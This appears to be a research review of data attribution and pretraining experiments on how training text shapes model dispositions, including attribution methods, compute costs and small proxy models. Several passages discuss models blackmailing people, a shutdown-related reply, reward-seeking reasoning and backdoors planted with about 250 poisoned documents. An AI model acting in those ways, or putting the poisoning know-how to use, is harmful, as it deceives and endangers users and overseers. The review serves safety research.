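Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing large groups of similar examples. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to adding up individual scores, which ignores overlap between examples. For each pair of examples, they add a term that is positive when the two push the model in similar directions. The corrected scores matched retraining results more closely in six tests, but these used small classifiers, not language models.

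Redundancy can also make the ranking wrong. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. The success rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero.

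Attribution can miss the correct documents partly because the usual loss has almost no gradient on words the model already predicts confidently, including the words that state the fact. Yu and colleagues replaced this loss with one based on log-odds and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Better methods can therefore correct the ranking, but we still can't infer the effect of a category of documents from the influence of a single one.

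The methods can also disagree when an insertion experiment succeeds. Inserting stories about scheming computers might make a model blackmail people, even though attribution correctly traces the same behavior in an existing model to thrillers about human criminals. If several categories of documents are each enough to produce a behavior, attribution can correctly identify one of them even though removing it would not change the behavior.

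### Using attribution to choose the experiment

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a whole data mixture are different interventions, so an estimate of one's effect doesn't justify a conclusion about another. It recommends using attribution to identify a property of the data, then testing that property in a limited training run.

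Coalson and colleagues studied toxicity in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33%, but noticeably damaged the model's language ability. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and stray words in harmless text. Once the researchers separated these and suppressed about 2% of the individual tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Removing the highest-scoring documents alone would have greatly understated the importance of toxic text.

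*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) combined attribution with retraining to trace the origin of induction heads during pretraining, in models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Induction heads are components that help a model continue a repeated pattern. Skipping the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' appearance. Duplicating those examples made the heads appear sooner, while skipping or duplicating random examples had little effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive text, including code and strings of nonsense. Inserting newly generated text with similar patterns made the heads develop faster in all four model sizes.

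The heads eventually became about equally strong with or without the influential examples, and still developed when training skipped 95% of all examples during the critical period. Chen, Luo and Pan describe the influential examples as both necessary and sufficient, but in the terms used here, they contributed to how fast the heads formed and were not necessary for them, which attribution alone would not have shown.

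For a disposition, a combined procedure could go as follows:

1. Score training examples for many replies that show the trait, and subtract their scores for similar replies that don't. This reduces the weight of text that affects only grammar or topic.
2. Read the top examples alongside random ones, and write down several categories that might explain them. For the shutdown reply, these would include fiction about machines and stories of people facing death.
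3. Build a filter for each category and apply it to the whole corpus, including documents with low scores, because redundancy may have hidden their importance.
4. Pretrain models without each category, without both, and without an equal amount of unrelated text. Give all of them the same post-training.
5. Add documents from each category back to the filtered corpus, with control documents for comparison.

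Since every pretraining run is expensive, the first two steps are most useful for reducing the number of categories to test. The results of the removal runs then fall into four groups:

| | Removal weakens the trait | Removal changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **High influence scores** | The category contributed to the trait | Other text can take its place, or the scores were wrong |
| **Low influence scores** | Many similar documents share the effect, or the scores missed it | Neither method gives a reason to suspect the category |

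When a category has high attribution scores but removing it changes nothing, researchers can run attribution again on the filtered model. If the highest scores for the shutdown reply move from fiction about machines to stories of people facing death, the next experiment should remove both categories.

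## What the experiments cost and what small models can stand in for

The cost of pretraining limits most of these experiments to one run per corpus and to fairly small models. A standard rule estimates the computation in a run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. The models that Tice and colleagues pretrained had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so each run took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. They report about 20,000 chip-hours per run on the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for training. The two figures fit if each chip performed about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly a third of its maximum, which is normal for a large run.

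### The price of a run

Renting an H100 on demand costs about $2 to $12 an hour, with a median near $3.39, according to Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*. One-year contracts cost less, though SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that their price rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Reserving chips from Amazon costs $5.97 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). One of Tice and colleagues' runs would cost about $68,000 at the median on-demand price, $47,000 at the March 2026 contract price, or $119,000 at Amazon's price.

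Companies routinely keep even the parameter counts of their commercial models secret (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026, *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*), so an estimate for a large model has to use an open one. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 after training it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. The rule counts only the parameters in use, so one training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 130 times as many as one of Tice and colleagues' runs.

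These are the costs at $3.39 an hour, assuming the same speed per chip throughout:

| Training | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining, 6.9B model | 36 | $120 |
| 50 billion tokens of midtraining, 6.9B model | 1,800 | $6,200 |
| One full run, 6.9B model | 20,000 | $68,000 |
| Two-by-two design with three seeds, 6.9B model | 240,000 | $810,000 |
| One run the size of Kimi K2 | 2.6 million | $9 million |

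The two-by-two design has four corpora, so three seeds make 12 runs. Three seeds are too few for a permutation test on just two corpora, because the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. In the two-by-two design, researchers can test the effect of stories about machines by shuffling the labels separately among the six runs that include stories about human blackmailers and the six that don't. This gives 20 × 20 = 400 arrangements and lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.005. Twelve runs are enough to detect a large effect that appears both with and without the other category of stories, but they give only a rough estimate of the interaction between the two categories. At the scale of Kimi K2, the same design would cost more than $100 million.

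The other steps, generating documents and fine-tuning, take little computation compared with pretraining. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million synthetic documents, about 11 billion tokens. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so a model with 32 billion parameters could write them with about 3% of the operations in one pretraining run, though generation tends to use chips less efficiently. Fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens adds less than 1% of the pretraining operations. A team that has already pretrained its models therefore saves almost no computation by testing only the base models.

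### Cheaper substitutes

Developers usually increase the amount of training text along with the number of parameters, so the computation needed for training grows with roughly the square of the model's size. In Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry's *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the largest model had 760 million parameters. A model 13 times smaller, with 57 million, took 175 times less computation to train.

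The table compares five ways to save money with a full run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model:

| Substitute | H100-hours | What researchers give up |
|---|---|---|
| A model a tenth of the size, with as many tokens per parameter | 200 | Traits and abilities that only larger models have |
| The same model with a quarter of the tokens | 5,000 | A fully trained model, and either the original dose or its share of the text |
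| Retraining the last tenth from a saved checkpoint | 2,000 | Any effect of changing earlier text |
| Inserting documents in a final 1 billion tokens | 36 | Sparse, early exposure, and any test of removal |
| Low-rank fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | About 24 | The same, and changes too complex for a low-rank update |

König and colleagues distinguish two risks. With a smaller model, researchers run the right experiment, but the result may not hold at the larger size. With late insertion or fine-tuning, they can use the full-sized model but may measure the wrong effect. For example, many privacy studies fine-tune a model on the same private text several times to estimate how much a model memorizes in pretraining. Models typically forget examples they saw once, early in pretraining, so these studies tend to overestimate memorization.

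To retrain a model from a checkpoint, researchers need the saved weights, the original order of the data, and the optimizer state, a record of recent updates that the training procedure uses to set the next one. Nadkarni and colleagues list the data order and optimizer state among their requirements, and in practice these limit the method to a few fully open models.

Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

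new W = W + (α/r) × B × A

Here B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, r = 128 means training about 1 million numbers instead of 17 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used r = 128 and α = 32 for their documents about animals. LoRA saves more memory than computation, because every token still passes through the whole model. If the documents have no effect, the small correction may be the reason, so the experiment should be repeated with full training.

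Late insertion also makes a good pilot. Baines and colleagues recommend applying SDF to a public chat model before any midtraining, to check that the model can learn the material and that the test can distinguish the two motives. They skipped this step at first and lost working and computing time. In their first version of the ship-dispatch task, the charter didn't always determine which crew to choose. When it didn't, the models chose the cheapest crew, so the test couldn't separate following the charter from seeking profit. A team can find such a fault with a pilot costing a few hundred dollars before spending hundreds of thousands.

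### Predicting the effect of training text from small runs

Developers often choose pretraining text by training small proxy models on each candidate corpus. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by training 1,050 models across 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. This took about 820,000 H100-hours, enough for about 41 of Tice and colleagues' runs.

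One study tested whether, for each pair of corpora, the one that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same amount of computation. Reliability varied greatly between benchmarks, and results on one set of easy science questions could be predicted with a hundred-thousandth of the computation that some others needed.

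Predictions were more accurate when scores varied widely between corpora but little between repeated runs. They also improved when Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability a small model gave to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. On two coding tests too hard for the small models, this raised the share of correct predictions from about chance to 80%. Measuring probabilities could also help with dispositions. Suppose filtering lowers the probability of the misaligned option from 48% to 40% on every question. A model that always picks the likelier option would choose the aligned one before and after filtering, so counting its choices would miss the shift.

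Magnusson and colleagues note that the total probability a model gives to all the possible answers, right and wrong, may reflect how familiar it is with the subject. A model trained on more text about AI could assign a higher probability to both options in an AI scenario without favouring either. Researchers measuring dispositions should therefore compare the probabilities of the two options with each other.

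Khaddaj and colleagues compared losses instead of benchmark scores. They trained models of several sizes on ten different corpora and found that the small models' losses generally rose and fell with those of the largest. This held even on some tests where the small models' answers were no better than guesses. The pattern failed on two question-answering tests for the smallest models, which used 370 times less computation than the largest. The loss has to be measured on the test in question because, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), loss on generic text is a poor guide to performance on particular tasks.

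Training settings can also reverse a comparison. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of a web corpus, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The looser version gave better results at one learning rate and worse results at a slightly higher one. They explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

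change in test loss ≈ −η (g_test · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, g and g_test are the gradients of the loss on the training text and the test text, and H describes the curvature of the test loss. At a very low learning rate, the first term dominates, so the comparison depends on how well the training text matches the test. At ordinary rates, the second term can reverse the order. When the researchers trained the small model at a very low rate, its ranking of 23 corpora correlated above 0.95 with that of a tuned 1-billion-parameter model.

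Training with a very low learning rate might show which of two corpora makes a model more likely to develop a disposition, but it could also leave the model too poorly trained to display it. None of these studies tested this. They measured knowledge, skills and text prediction, and their largest models had about a billion parameters.

### Small models and dispositions

The ship-dispatch experiments give the clearest warning against relying on a single small model. After training on examples that fitted both the charter and the profit motive, models chose between the two. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model followed the charter when it had trained on documents about the charter instead of unrelated text:

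| Tokens of midtraining | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GLM-4.5-Air (110B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −1 | −3 | – | – |
| 5 million | +1 | +10 | +8 | – |
| 19 million | – | +31 | +14 | – |
| 50 million | +3 | +43 | +36 | – |
| 190 million | – | – | +32 | +53 |

The 4-billion-parameter model showed no real response at any dose. It could apply the charter, since it chose the charter's crew about 95% of the time after training on 8,192 examples that all followed it, but apparently it couldn't turn descriptions of other dispatchers into a preference of its own.

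Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining never influenced this model, but one of their results suggests otherwise. When 2% of the examples favoured the charter, the model with 50 million tokens of charter documents followed it 26% of the time, compared with 11% for its control. The documents may have had an effect that appeared only when a few examples also favoured the charter. This comparison used one run per condition, so the difference could also be chance.

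Researchers who tested only the smallest model would probably have concluded that documents don't shape motives, while those who tested only the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models might have concluded that size hardly matters. Small differences between results mean little, because the 27-billion-parameter controls ranged from 26% to 43% even though they differed only in the amount of unrelated text.

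The trend does not run in the same direction in every experiment. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, documents about reward hacking increased reward-seeking reasoning more in larger models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh expect documents to affect the most advanced models substantially more than small ones, because fine-tuning on narrow bad examples made GPT-4o misaligned far more often than it did a smaller open model. That result, however, is evidence about demonstrations rather than documents.

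*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend after post-training. The researchers planted comments favouring one of two named entities in the pretraining text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using the same proportion of comments for each model. The effect on the base models was about the same at every size. After the same fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. A small proxy would have overstated how much of the preference remains in a larger assistant. Korbak and colleagues also found little effect on realistic tasks when they tested documents about AI in a larger reasoning model, although that model's training differed in many other ways.

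An effect can also rise with model size and then fall. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained models on documents saying that unsafe behaviour belongs to a special context, marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned the models on risky advice inside that context and tested them outside it. In a model with 120 billion parameters, the documents lowered the average misalignment rate on six general tests from 41% to 17%. The benefit didn't carry over reliably to models from the same family with 30 and 550 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that the method is sensitive to the training settings. If so, settings that suit one size can make an effect seem to vanish at another.

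### The number of documents or their share

Anyone scaling up an insertion experiment has to decide whether to hold constant the number of inserted tokens or their share of the training text. Tice and colleagues inserted 5.5 billion tokens, about 1% of the training text. In a corpus of 15.5 trillion tokens, 5.5 billion would be only 0.035%, and a 1% share would take 155 billion.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the trigger made a model write gibberish. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text.

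Adding 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of every size tested, but 100 weren't enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The researchers also retrained a 6.9-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining, teaching it to switch to German when it saw a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. This agreement suggests that retraining from a checkpoint is a fair substitute for full pretraining, at least for backdoors.

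Even for planted habits, the amount of other text can matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning models to answer Michael in German and other prompts normally. At a batch size of 128 examples per training step, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the habit. With 500, adding clean examples weakened the habit once an average batch contained less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the habit appeared in 42% to 62% of answers at best, even among 400,000 clean examples. The number of documents may therefore determine the effect only above some minimum.

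A broad trait probably depends more on the rest of the training text than a backdoor does. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger phrase, so they offer little evidence against the backdoor, however many there are. But a web corpus contains a lot of text about how AIs behave, and a larger corpus contains more, so a fixed number of stories about scheming computers would be a shrinking share of that text. Souly and colleagues showed that a tiny share of the text can be enough to teach a new behaviour, but not that it can shift a tendency that much of the other text also influences.

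Whether an effect depends on the number of documents or on their share of the training data also matters for removal experiments. Natural text about AI makes up a roughly similar share of any large web corpus, so larger models train on more of it. A removal experiment on a small model may therefore understate how much this text shapes a large one if the number matters, but may be a fair guide if the share does. Tice and colleagues leave the question open.

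Researchers also have to choose how often to repeat the inserted documents. In one comparison from *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model learned better from 36 repetitions of the same text than from 24, while an 80-million-parameter model did better with 24. A repetition count that suits a small pilot model may cause a larger model to memorize the documents.

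### Rules for a proxy study

A few rules follow for researchers who can't afford to run the experiment at full size:

- **Choose a trait that the small model can show.** Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because their models couldn't handle long tasks with tools. Blackmail by email needs a more capable model.
- **Run two positive controls.** Training on direct examples shows whether the model can perform the behaviour at all. Training on documents that describe some simple, harmless habit shows whether it acts on descriptions. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma passed the first kind of check and might well have failed the second.
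- **Use at least three sizes from one family.** Researchers should keep the number of tokens per parameter fixed and tune the learning rate at each size.
- **Vary the dose in two ways.** One series should keep the number of inserted tokens constant as the model grows, and the other should keep their share constant.
- **Put the savings into seeds.** With the same number of tokens per parameter, a 2.3-billion-parameter run takes a ninth as much computation as a 6.9-billion-parameter run, and a 770-million-parameter run takes about an eightieth. Training both smaller sizes on two corpora with three seeds each would take about 15,000 H100-hours, less than a single run at the largest size.
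- **Treat a null result as uninformative if the model failed a positive control.** The result then reflects the weakness of the model and gives no evidence about the text.

Even a clear trend supports only cautious extrapolation. Suppose researchers measure the effect of filtering at these three sizes, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and fit a straight line against the logarithm of model size. At 560 billion parameters, the predicted effect would have a standard error of about 18 points. This assumes that the line stays straight, which experiments on small models can't establish. König and colleagues conclude that only experiments at a larger scale can establish whether a result from small models holds for larger ones. One pair of larger training runs, with and without the text, would be a much better check than another set of small ones.
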